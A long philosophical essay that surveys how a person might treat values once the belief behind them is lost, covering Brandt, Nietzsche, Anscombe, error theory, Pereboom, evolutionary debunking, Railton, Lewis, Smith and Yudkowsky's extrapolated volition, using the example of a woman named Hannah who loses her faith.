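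The abolitionist has a better option if the conclusion has gained other support. Someone who began to see enslaved people as equals because of a belief about souls may then have noticed how much they suffered and what they lost, and those facts do not depend on God. So the origin of a value is a reason to check whether the person has any reason for it now. Opposition to slavery passes that check easily. A ban on working on the Sabbath may not, if the person's only reason was that God had ordered it. A sceptic could reply that the abolitionist finds the suffering of strangers so compelling only after years of believing in equal souls. That may be true, but the suffering is still real.

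Yudkowsky's last suggestion is that the right rule may depend on results that nobody has the computing power to predict. Combining bare emotions with true facts might produce something selfish and rather angry, with most of human altruism missing. If people kept their theories, they might end up with a mess of assertions about who is going to Hell and why capitalism is bad. One person could perhaps look at both outcomes and reject whichever was horrifying. Yudkowsky himself objects that an ancient Greek who looked ahead this way might have recoiled at how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle. The person looking can judge only by their existing values, so they will tend to prefer whatever is familiar.

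### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to test desires one at a time in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it is much narrower than the treatments known by that name. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may add evaluative language, rewards, punishments, the prestige of an authority or an artificially induced state such as relaxation, because any of these could bring somebody else's values into the process. A desire is rational if it would survive the procedure or result from it, and irrational if it would not survive.

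Brandt applied the test to core values as well as to means. He went further than Hume, because he thought people could fault a passion for the way they had learned it. He also expected the test to settle practical questions. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new post after going through the procedure.

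MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) spell out two of the conditions. To represent information vividly, the person must be alert, picture it in plenty of detail and have no doubt that it is true. The information is whatever the science of the person's own time could supply. The notes raise the question of why Brandt left out truths that science has not yet established. The omission matters because someone who valued caloric when the best scientists believed in it would probably have passed the test.

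Brandt's book describes four kinds of mistaken desire. Two are the would-be stockbroker's desire, which rests on a false belief about the parents, and the drive for wealth that comes from childhood poverty. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives examples of the other two. One person dislikes a low-prestige job they might enjoy, because their culture or misleading advertising taught them to look down on it. Another was once bitten by a dog and assumes that all dogs bite. Brandt later listed seven defects in an abstract in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), including the influence of a temporary mood and the suggestions of teachers. Devotion to a God who does not exist could count as both a product of false belief and something a teacher suggested.

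*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, illustrates the procedure with a baby who comes to associate condensed milk with being cared for. As an adult, this person has an overwhelming craving for the milk and neglects friendship and other sources of emotional support. Under Brandt's procedure, they would repeatedly remind themselves, in detail, that the milk and the care were separate things that happened to come together, and that friends can give affection. Brandt calls this discrimination, and he relies on it more than on other ways of unlearning a desire, such as pairing the milk with something unpleasant. If the craving would fade under this treatment, it is irrational. The wish for care would presumably survive, and the person could then look for care among friends. As with caloric, they would have kept an early feeling and dropped a mistaken idea of what satisfies it.

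But people acquire nearly all their likings by some such association. Brandt saw that a careless version of his test would make it irrational to be fond of Christmas carols, to feel affection for one's mother or even to want one's own happiness. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the reminders would actually diminish it. Piper objects that the word "would" still refers to an imagined situation, so Brandt has not separated what would actually happen from what conceivably could. This objection seems too quick, because sugar would dissolve in water and sand would not, and that is a real difference between them even if both stay dry.

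The complaint that nobody knows which desires would fade is harder to answer. Sennett points out that the therapies Brandt drew on often combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, and that Brandt gives no argument that the information would work by itself. It is also unclear what the fading would prove. Drugs and conditioning change desires too, and few people would conclude that a desire was mistaken because a drug removed it. If someone lost their devotion to justice after a thousand vivid reminders that human beings consist of atoms, they might have discovered an error, or they might just have become bored.

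### Whether there is a clean place to go back to

Culture shapes even the feelings that going back is supposed to recover, those that came before any theory. A child of devout parents may feel guilty about missing prayers years before the child can state any theory of God's will, yet the guilt exists because of the parents' theory. If the child later loses the faith and returns to the feelings that came before any theory, the guilt will be among them.

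Going back further doesn't help much. Brandt thought that people find some things pleasant because creatures that did not enjoy them would not have survived, and that people come to want many other things by association. Someone who removed everything they had learned would be left with bodily needs and a few inborn pleasures, which is very little to build a life on. There is also no reason to trust a feeling more because it is inborn, since the feelings of the Hive Queen's subjects were inborn too.

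Brandt accepted that people might learn some desires so firmly when young that no amount of information would change them, and his test counts those desires as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, or of an alcoholic who has lost family, friends and job, would then be rational too. The guilt about prayers could also pass the test, simply because the parents' teaching was thorough. Sennett suggests a more plausible scheme, in which desires are irrational if the facts change them, rational if the facts create or strengthen them, and non-rational if the facts have no effect. A former believer could then regard the stubborn guilt as non-rational, and would not have to obey it or get rid of it.

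The objection from culture rules out finding a self that nobody else has influenced, but going back to the feeling behind a theory doesn't require one. It requires only that we identify a particular error and have some idea of what depended on it. An accountant who finds a wrong figure in March can correct every total from March onwards without proving that January was perfect. Similarly, former believers can stop treating guilt about missed prayers as a reason to pray once they see that the guilt made sense only if someone was listening. They can keep their guilt about cruelty, because cruelty still has a victim. But two people from different cultures may do all this carefully and still have different feelings. If neither set of feelings depends on a factual error, going back gives them no way to choose between the two.

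## The case for giving the value up

Friedrich Nietzsche doubted that people who lose their faith have untouched moral feelings to go back to. His example in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) was the English novelist George Eliot, who gave up Christianity as a young woman and later wrote novels full of sympathy and duty. He complained that the English held on to Christian morality even more firmly after they stopped believing in the Christian God. He thought that giving up the faith meant giving up the right to its morality.

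Nietzsche saw Christianity as a single system that falls apart without belief in God. He said Christians assume that only God can know what is good for human beings. In his view, their morality is a command, so its authority depends on whoever gave it. He thought English unbelievers felt they could tell good from evil by intuition only because Christianity had trained them so thoroughly that they had forgotten where their intuitions came from.

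A former believer who hates cruelty can still point to its victims as a reason, even if they learned to care from the Church. Many Christians would also reject Nietzsche's description of their religion. Some held that God makes his law known to all adults through their own knowledge of good and evil, and people don't obviously lose that knowledge when they change their minds about who supplied it. Nietzsche's remark is more damaging to values that made sense only inside the system. Someone who thinks pride is the worst sin because it sets a creature against its creator will struggle to explain why it is worse than cruelty if there is no creator.

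### Anscombe on the moral "ought"

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the narrower argument that people should stop using the words "moral obligation", "moral duty" and "morally ought", if they psychologically could, because people had kept using them after giving up the belief that gave them their sense.

The ordinary "ought" is easy to understand. A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But when people say that a man morally ought not to cheat his creditors, they mean to pass an absolute verdict on him, like a court's finding of guilt. Anscombe found nothing like this in Aristotle, who had words for "unjust" and "disgraceful" but no general word for "wrong". She traced this moral "ought" to the idea of divine law, which Christianity took from the Torah and which the Stoics also held. To believers in a divine lawgiver,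 being obliged means being bound by that law. Over many centuries this idea became part of the language, and the feeling of being bound remained after people had stopped believing in the law.

Anscombe asks the reader to imagine a society that has abolished criminal law and forgotten the courts but still uses the word "criminal". A philosopher there might decide that a special feeling gives the word its meaning. She thought Hume had been in much the same position with "ought", which had become "a word of mere mesmeric force". It could still affect people strongly but no longer expressed a real concept.

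She also considered what might replace the lawgiver. She objected that a society's customs can be vile. Kant's idea that people legislate for themselves seemed to her as absurd as calling each private decision a majority vote of one to nil. People who took nature as their lawgiver might conclude that they should eat the weak. A contract would create obligations, but nobody can enter one unknowingly. She had more sympathy for a standard based on human virtues, much as a full set of teeth is the standard for our species even though many people lack some, but she insisted that such a standard is no longer a law.

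Anscombe advised replacing "morally wrong" with more specific words, such as "untruthful" and "unjust". Punishing a man for a crime he plainly did not commit is unjust, and people can see this without settling whether it is also "morally wrong". So Anscombe, a Catholic who believed in a divine lawgiver, asked unbelievers to give up much less than Nietzsche did. They could still call an act unjust, but they would stop adding that it was morally wrong. They would notice the loss when they met someone who did not care about justice, since, as Anscombe remarked in passing, the dishonesty of an act has no influence on such a person. A believer could tell him that he was still bound to act justly. An unbeliever who followed Anscombe's advice could call him unjust, but proving that an unjust man is a bad man would require an account of virtue that she thought philosophers did not yet have.

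In *Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?*, Lowder (2025) replies that moral obligation was never much like law. A legislature can repeal a law, and the law applies only within its territory, but no legislature could make murder right. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Erik Wielenberg, in which someone can save a baby from torture by lifting a finger. Wielenberg thinks this person is obliged to lift it simply because the torture would be so terrible, whether or not anybody has commanded it. Anscombe could accept nearly all of this, agree that keeping the finger still would be monstrously cruel, and ask what the word "obliged" adds. Lowder's complaint that she didn't consider every alternative is harder to answer, because she argued against five possible replacements for divine law and there may be others.

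### Mackie's error theory

According to Pigden's *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, Anscombe saw the moral "ought" as a "senseless survivor" from a defunct way of thinking. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought instead that moral claims made sense but were false. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that people who call an act wrong imply that there is a reason not to do it whatever anyone wants, and that this reason is part of the world. He thought such a fact would be unlike anything else people know of, and that detecting it would require an equally strange faculty. He also thought that differences in ways of life explained moral disagreements between societies better than the idea that some societies perceived the moral facts more accurately.

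Richard Joyce later built an error theory in two steps, which *Ethics Without Errors* (Dines, 2023) sets out. He first identifies a commitment that is essential to a concept, then argues that nothing in the world satisfies it. A witch, for example, must have magical powers, and nobody has them, so there are no witches. But people once believed that motion was absolute, and when they learned otherwise they didn't conclude that nothing moves. To tell such cases apart, Joyce asks what the concept was for. People talked about witches to pick out women with supernatural powers, so the talk is pointless if nobody has such powers. They talked about motion to keep track of things changing place, which they can still do. Joyce thinks obligation is like the witch case, because an obligation must give people a reason to act regardless of their desires, and he thinks there are no such reasons.

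Someone who wants to keep morality will class it with motion. Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that moral requirements might depend on what people want, as ordinary advice does. If so, people can still call cruelty wrong, even though they were mistaken about the source of morality's authority. Joyce's test doesn't settle the dispute, because moral talk has more than one use. People use it to restrain the unwilling, which may well require reasons that hold regardless of desires. They also use it to work out how to live with others who are willing to cooperate, and it is much less clear that this use requires such reasons.

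Dines accepts that people may be wrong about one part of morality, as a utilitarian might think they are about moral rights. But he argues that no error theory can discredit all of ethics, because people can't do without ethical thought in practice. Taken alone, this seems to infer that ethical thought isn't mistaken from the fact that people need it. His better argument is that an error theorist who wants to discredit all of ethics must identify a definite mistake, and the more definite the mistake is, the more likely it becomes that some ways of thinking about how to live don't involve it.

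### What an error theorist should do next

Many error theorists reject practical nihilism, the view that nobody has any reason to do anything. They think people's desires give them reasons, so these theorists can still ask what it would be useful to do with moral beliefs. Lutz, in *The ‘Now What’ Problem for Error Theory*, imagines Errol, who has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, says that it is awful and asks if he agrees. Errol is about to say yes when he remembers that, according to his dissertation, nothing is awful in the sense she means.

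Abolitionists such as Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner think Errol should stop using moral language, as chemists stopped talking about phlogiston, the substance they had once thought burning things released. He would then avoid saying things he believes are false. Garner also thinks morality helps promote war and other conflicts. Lutz objects that Errol would lose a great deal. If he tells Rachel that the killer did nothing wrong, he may lose her friendship, and if he says only that he hates serial killers, she may notice that he is avoiding the question. Without moral habits, he might also find it easier to do things he would later regret. And he learned those habits so early that he may be unable to drop them.

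Moral error theory holds that all moral beliefs are false. Conservationists, including Jonas Olson, think people who accept it should keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and attend to the theory only in places like the seminar room. A comparison in Jaquet (2020), *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, makes this advice more plausible. If all beliefs about arithmetic turned out to be false because numbers do not exist, people would still be wise to believe that 1 + 1 = 2. Atheists, however, rarely go on believing that God is omniscient.

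The problem with conservationism is that it requires people to both believe and disbelieve that murder is wrong. Olson replies that people already do this kind of thing, for instance when they get carried along by a brilliant speech from a politician they know to be a liar. Lutz answers that they have just changed their minds for the length of the speech. Even if Olson is right, his advice is unlikely to help someone who has lost a core value, because they need it most when they are wondering what their life is for, which is also when they are likely to remember the theory.

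Joyce recommends fictionalism, in which people treat morality as a story and play along with it. He compares them to a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast who tours London pointing out where Holmes saw Moriarty. Errol could then agree with Rachel without believing anything false, and the story might strengthen his resolve when he was tempted to behave badly. Lutz thinks it is irrational to act on something one only pretends to believe. The enthusiast will happily cross London to see where Holmes lived, but would not rely on Holmes to find a missing child. Morality sometimes requires large sacrifices, and someone who regards the requirement as part of a story can stop playing along at any time.

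Lutz proposes that Errol replace his old belief that murder is wrong with the belief that he disapproves of murder. Other philosophers would substitute a belief about the distress an act causes, or would have him disapprove of the act without forming any belief about it. All these substitutes can move him to act, and none requires strange moral facts. But they seem to make it harder for people to disagree. If Jim reports that he disapproves of homosexuality and Pam reports that she approves of it, both reports can be true. Defenders of substitution answer that Jim and Pam still have opposed attitudes, as two people do when one wants a war to end and the other wants it to continue.

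Jaquet argues that these substitutes are not moral judgements, and that an abolitionist can use every one of them. Garner himself suggested replacing morality with other "motivational aids". If Jaquet is right, people would lose less through abolition than it first appeared, because they could give up moral beliefs but keep their compassion and keep arguing about who gets hurt. Someone who favours a rescue might say that the substitutionist has kept the value and is reluctant to admit it. People would still lose the thought that the killer's acts would be wrong even if everyone, including Errol, came to approve of them. Anyone who cares about that thought will not accept a belief about their own attitudes in its place.

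### Pereboom on doing without desert

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom has worked out in detail what people would lose, and what they could keep, if nobody had the free will needed to deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), he rejects *basic desert*, the idea that people who knowingly do wrong deserve blame just for having done it, whatever good or harm the blame might do. To isolate this idea, other sceptics imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anyone. If the judge ought to treat the cruel worse than the kind, the only possible reason is that the cruel deserve it in this basic sense.

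Pereboom's main argument uses four cases in which Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In the second, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, which led to this decision. He can usually regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and he has no irresistible urge to kill. Many people feel that he does not deserve to suffer for what he did. In the fourth case, ordinary natural causes replace the neuroscientists. Pereboom challenges anyone who would blame this Plum to name a difference that matters. He sees none, because in each case factors beyond Plum's control ultimately produced the decision. He thinks Plum would still not deserve blame if the decision were partly a matter of chance, because Plum would not settle which way it went.

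If this is right, people should give up resentment, indignation and punishment meant to pay wrongdoers back. They can still judge that Plum acted wrongly, ask him why he did it, and demand that he apologise or change. Pereboom justifies these demands by their future benefits, which include protecting others, making reconciliation possible and improving Plum's character. Courts could still detain dangerous people and try to reform them. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014) quotes his claim that the view is compatible with "a secure sense of meaning in life".

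Giving up desert does mean losing something, however. Suppose a murderer is now old, harmless and truly sorry, and nobody else will ever learn how the court treats him. On Pereboom's view there seems to be no reason left to punish him, and the victim's family may feel that this fails to do justice to the crime. But not all philosophers who keep desert find the alternative bleak. In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, John Martin Fischer writes that he isn't a sceptic but finds the view "very plausible, and even deeply attractive".

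Those who want to keep desert can accept that the cases are alike and hold that even the programmed Plum deserves blame, which many people find hard to believe. Or they can look for a difference between the cases, for example that the neuroscientists intended the result, but Pereboom's defenders can then change the story to remove that difference. Strawson's account suggests a third reply, that resentment responds to ill will, which Plum showed. This explains well why people resent Plum, but Pereboom is asking whether Plum deserves what they would like to do to him. Whoever is right, Pereboom's method is useful for other discarded concepts. He asks of each practice connected with blame whether it depends on basic desert, so he doesn't have to accept or reject them all together.

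### Evolutionary debunking

Some arguments for giving up values are based on how people acquired them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person is no longer justified in holding it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. It shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true, and the argument's conclusion is that those values are therefore unjustified.

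How much we would have to give up depends on which values the argument covers. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it against egoism but not against impartial concern for everyone. Others use it against retribution, which would support Pereboom, or against favouring our own species. Someone could accept all these arguments and still keep a recognisable morality. But Joyce's and Sharon Street's versions apply to moral values in general.

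The most ambitious version leaves no way to correct the damage, because people would need some value to judge which correction was an improvement. Dale and Saad, who write about what values to give AI systems, imagine an engineer whose evidence misleadingly supports this version. They think she should not simply build her own values into a system. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory would not avoid the problem, because her choice of that instruction would also rest on a value judgement.

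People who want to keep their values have several replies. Dale and Saad note that when an argument targets a very large share of someone's beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to overhaul the beliefs. Most people are surer that torture is bad than of any theory about how natural selection relates to moral truth. Street instead thinks the argument defeats the view that moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, and she concludes that moral facts depend on those attitudes. Similarly, explaining the history of a rule of etiquette doesn't refute it, because people's attitudes settle what counts as polite.

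The comparison with the pill also works better for beliefs than for desires. Someone who learns that a pill gave them a taste for liquorice can go on enjoying liquorice. If the pill had made them adore the man who sold it, they would want to be rid of the feeling, because it would threaten other things they care about. A debunking argument is therefore strongest against people who thought their values reflected an independent moral truth. Others might learn where a value came from and find that nothing else they care about counts against it.

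### Mistaken values and unmet ones

Learning that you can never have something doesn't show that you were wrong to want it. A widow might expect to see her husband again after death, then stop believing in an afterlife. She was mistaken about what would happen, but she still thinks it would be good to see him, and she doesn't need a theory of the soul to know what she is missing. In expected-utility terms, she values the reunion as much as before, but its probability is now zero whatever she does, so her other values have to guide her choices.

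Hume's account of mistaken passions fits her case well. Her hope of reunion depended on a false belief, so the hope ends. Her grief depends on the belief that her husband is gone for good, which she now thinks is true, so losing her faith has given her more reason to grieve.

Unlike the widow, a person who valued caloric has no reason to wish it existed once they understand heat, because they have the warm room they wanted. This suggests a rough test for telling an unmet value from a mistaken one. If the person knows the facts and still wishes the thing were real, the value is probably unmet rather than mistaken. Someone who obeyed God only out of fear of hell is unlikely to wish that hell existed, but someone who loved God may well wish that God existed, and is then more like the widow.

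The test is less conclusive for free will, because sceptics disagree over what is missing. Some think basic desert is a coherent idea but that the world, as science describes it, rules it out. If they are right, a person could wish the world were different and be sorry that nobody truly deserves praise. Others think the idea is incoherent, which would make it hard to say what that person was wishing for. Not everyone mourns such a loss, and Derek Parfit found it liberating to stop believing in a separate, enduring self.

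One reason to give up an unmet value is that a desire nothing can satisfy may bring only pain. The Stoics advised people not to set their hearts on what they cannot control. The widow could reply that to stop wanting her husband's company she would have to care less about him, and that she would rather have the pain. Someone who wants her to keep the value might say that part of its object survives in her memories of him or in the children they raised, but while these may comfort her, she still cannot talk to him.

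## The case for asking what one would want with full knowledge and reflection

The widow who would rather keep her pain is choosing among her own desires. People often make such choices badly because they are tired, frightened or misinformed. Idealised reflection, the last of the four options, is meant to correct for this by basing the choice on what they would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Brandt's procedure was a limited version, since it relied on facts alone.

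Suppose Hannah believes her duties are God's commands. She visits a lonely neighbour every week, keeps her promises, does no work on the Sabbath, and has not spoken to her brother since he married outside the faith. Then she stops believing in God. A fully informed Hannah might care about some of these duties for other reasons, and so might keep those and drop the rest, even though all four had the same justification.

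### Railton's dehydrated traveller

In an essay first published in 1986 and reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) defends an ideal advisor theory. His example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness.

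Railton imagines a second Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, can imagine any outcome vividly, and never makes a mistake about how to achieve an end. Lonnie-Plus does not report what he wants for himself, since he isn't the one who is ill. He considers what he would want to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, and he chooses clear fluids. Writing A for the actual person and A+ for the informed one, the rule is roughly this:

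X is good for A if A+ would want A to seek X in A's actual circumstances.

Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and his situation, not because Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. Lonnie-Plus would want them because he knows those facts.

To explain why Lonnie should care what Lonnie-Plus would want, Railton says that people who wonder whether something is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little about it or have been captivated by one or two striking features. They would worry less if they learned that they would still want it with full information, and more if they learned that they wouldn't, which most would count against acting on the desire. Railton admits that this reaction may be merely psychological and not required by logic. That may be enough for a former believer, because she already doubts her values and wants to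 know whether the doubt is justified.

Nobody can consult their fully informed self, but Railton thinks people get some of the same benefit from experience. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a 7-Up sign, buys a bottle because it reminds him of home, and drinks several more before bed. The next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never learn why they help. Railton argues that creatures who could not adjust their wants in this way would not have lasted long. He also says the process is unreliable, that many people never discover some of their most basic interests, and that a culture can teach people to want what harms them.

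In the same way, if Hannah telephones her brother and they are both happier for it, she has some evidence about what she would want if she were better informed. But Railton's rule concerns what is good *for* a person, and he gives a separate account of moral rightness. Hannah wants to know whether she has a duty to make the weekly visits, and she may already know that her life would be more pleasant without them.

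### Lewis and Smith on whose reflection counts

In *Dispositional theories of value*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1999) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His formula is more general than Railton's because it covers values of every kind. Lewis also asks what people would themselves value if their own conditions were better, rather than what an informed adviser would want for someone in worse circumstances.

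This approach also lets people's values rest on their own attitudes and affections. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's description of his view as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". What Hannah can correctly call good depends on her attitudes, but she can be wrong about it because she is not in ideal conditions. Lewis disliked moral systems that give everyone's interests equal weight, and called them a betrayal of people's particular affections. So on his view Hannah might find that her brother matters to her because he is her brother, without having to show that every rational being ought to care about him as much.

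In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith offers an account of what is right, which he presents as compatible with Lewis's theory. He begins with a puzzle. A moral judgement seems to be a belief, and it seems to motivate the person who makes it. Yet if Hume was right, a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. While Hannah had her faith, the puzzle hardly affected her, because she believed that God had commanded the visits and she wanted to obey him. Now that she has lost her faith, it is less clear why believing the visits are right should motivate her to make them.

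Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, argues that a belief about what one has reason to do is a belief about what one would want if one's desires met every requirement of reason. Suppose Hannah believes that she would want to visit her neighbour if her desires were fully rational, yet she feels no desire to go. Her desires then don't fit her belief, and rational people tend to bring the two into line. She might still stay at home out of exhaustion or despair, but she would be failing by her own standards. This gives her a way to be moved by a duty that nobody commanded, which Anscombe doubted was possible for unbelievers.

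Smith also distinguishes following an ideal self's advice from following its example. A perfectly rational Hannah could discuss religion with her brother all evening without losing her temper, but the real Hannah would be shouting within ten minutes. If she followed her ideal self's example, she would go to dinner and ruin the reconciliation. Her ideal self, knowing what she is like, would advise her to write a letter instead. Smith thinks only the advice matters, and this case seems to support him.

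Smith's largest disagreement is over whether everyone's ideal self must give the same advice. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people who start with different desires could end with different ones, however well they reasoned, and would then have different reasons for acting. Smith replies that a desire is too arbitrary to justify anything if it depends on the desires someone happened to start with. He therefore holds that people have reasons for acting only if they would all come to want the same things under ideal conditions. He accepts that this may never happen, in which case nobody has any such reasons.

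This is risky for someone like Hannah. God's commands applied to her whether she liked them or not, and a desire that every rational person would share would have some of the same authority. But if rational people would not agree, she loses all her duties, including those that Lewis would have let her keep. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith does not justify either the claim that reasons require agreement or his confidence that people would agree.

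More recently, Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, has tried to show that ideal agents would share certain desires because they are agents. On his account, every agent can to some degree find out what the world is like and get what it wants, and an ideal agent has both abilities fully and securely. But an agent lasts through time, so its earlier self could deceive or sabotage its later self. If it merely happened not to want to do so, its abilities would be fragile. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must want, as an end in itself, to have these abilities and not to interfere with its own use of them. Other people can deceive and sabotage it too, so he extends the argument to them and concludes that all ideal agents would want every agent to have these abilities and would not want to interfere with anyone else's use of them.

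If the argument works, Hannah has a reason to keep her promises, since people who rely on a false promise end up with false beliefs and spoiled plans. She also has a reason to help a neighbour who can no longer manage alone, but no similar reason to avoid work on the Sabbath. However, being excellent at something may not include wanting to remain excellent. A chess player could be as strong as anyone can be and have no wish to play tomorrow. Smith would say that this player's strength is insecure, but a critic could agree and still deny that this makes the player any worse at chess.

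### Extrapolated volition and its three directions

Yudkowsky's version does not require everyone to agree. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that when people ask what is right, they are asking, if the question means anything, where their current way of making decisions would lead if they could improve it in certain ways.

People do something similar when they run an errand intelligently. If a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator and you find only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see what you see. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition.

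He thinks a person's volition can differ from their present decision in three main ways. They might know more facts. They might have time to consider more arguments and judge which are sound, as when someone bent on revenge against a rival family gives it up after a long talk about what feuds do to societies. Or they might know themselves better and have more self-control. Arbital's example is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes the motive is pure public spirit. If the campaigner could read a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and would change their mind.

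If God does not exist, a fully informed Hannah would know this, and she would lose the reason she had for all four duties. But she would also know how long the days between visits seem to her neighbour, which of her friends have made plans that depend on her promises, and how her brother felt when she returned his letters unopened. These facts give her reasons to keep visiting, to keep her promises and to end the silence. She might also learn that her children love the Sabbath because it is the one day when nobody is in a hurry. If so, she has a reason to keep a day of rest, though not one that would stop her from working that day in an emergency.

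More arguments could take her further. One of the oldest comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether God commands acts because they are right or they are right because God commands them. Hannah might once have said that God, being good, would never command cruelty. If she meant this as praise, she was already judging God by a standard independent of his commands, and she can still use that standard. Someone might also persuade her that strangers in another country need her evenings more than her neighbour does, and she could end up with a more demanding morality than the one she lost.

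Better self-knowledge might show Hannah that she kept up the silence with her brother partly out of jealousy, and that faith gave her a respectable reason for it. Few people who learned this about themselves would want to continue the silence. She might also discover that she visited her neighbour partly to impress her congregation. This should not count against the visits in the same way, because the neighbour is just as lonely whatever Hannah's motives were. Self-control is harder to deal with because, as Arbital concedes, it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Hannah is still half devout and may be divided on that question.

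Yudkowsky's closest example to Hannah's case is another story about Fred, who lives on imaginary islands. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but in fact he hates Steve and made up the rest. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that there are no celestial beings. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The story shows how an ideal can outlast the myth that first expressed it, but it cannot show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky decided how Fred would develop.

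The same is true of Hannah. She would probably keep much of her concern for other people, observe the Sabbath as a custom, and speak to her brother. It is less clear what would happen to her feeling that she answered to someone who knew her completely. No fact about her neighbour can replace that feeling, and a fully informed Hannah might miss it, as the widow misses her husband.

### Arguments that only overpower a mind

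Some things could change Hannah's mind without giving her a reason. Arbital mentions that certain patterns of rotating spirals might be able to take over a human brain. More familiar methods include keeping someone awake for three nights or mocking them until they are ashamed to disagree. A preacher might use these methods to bring Hannah back to her faith, or an atheist might use them to drive her out of it. If every change of mind counted, her volition would depend on which of them reached her first.

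Yudkowsky therefore counts only arguments that meet conditions the person would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely persuades. This looks circular, because Hannah's views about which conditions to endorse might also change as she reflected. He agrees that a person cannot define wisdom as whatever they would call wisdom if they were wiser. But they can ask what they would call wisdom if they knew more and had longer to think, then use that answer to ask the question again. Hannah can start from what she already believes, for example that she should not trust a conclusion reached after three nights without sleep.

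### Why a pill cannot make killing right

If what is right depends on what a person would want, we need to explain why changing the person would not change what is right. Suppose somebody offers Hannah a pill that would make her want to kill people, and keep wanting it however long she reflected. She should not reason that the pill is harmless because killing will be fine once she has swallowed it. Arbital treats this as one of the ordinary convictions about morality that a good theory has to preserve. Others are that people can be mistaken about what is right, and that a division of an apple pie can be unfair even if nobody who gets a slice notices.

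One way to preserve them is to say that right acts carry an invisible label which human minds detect imperfectly. Yudkowsky rejects this because no such labels exist and, if they did, it would be unclear why anyone should care about them. Switching the labels could not make it good to murder a child. He compares rightness to number. Six apples on a table carry no "six" label, but there are six of them even if someone miscounts or nobody looks. A pill that made someone see seven would not add an apple. Counting is a procedure that gives a definite answer for any table, and Yudkowsky thinks rightness is the result of a much more complicated procedure, which people carry out imperfectly whenever they think about what to do.

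The procedure belongs to the mind a person has now. Let m be Hannah's present mind, and let E(m) be the complete set of verdicts she would reach about every possible act if she extended her thinking in the three directions. When Hannah uses the word "right", she means

right = E(m).

The pill would give Hannah a different mind, n, with different verdicts, E(n). But when she considers the pill today, she uses the verdicts of her present mind, E(m), which condemn killing in every situation, including those in which she has taken the pill. After taking it, she would want to do something other than what is right. The pill could make killing right only if the right act in each situation were defined by the mind Hannah had in that situation, and Yudkowsky doesn't define it that way. Lewis had a similar worry about his own theory. He wrote that it does not quite imply that different things would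 have been values if people had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

This helps explain why losing a faith is not like swallowing the pill, even though both change what a person wants. Suppose that a year ago, while she still believed, Hannah had asked what was right. Her extrapolated verdicts would have taken account of every relevant fact, including God's non-existence. So giving up her belief moved her closer to the verdicts she was already trying to reach. She learns nothing from the pill, and nothing in her present thinking leads towards the wants it would give her.

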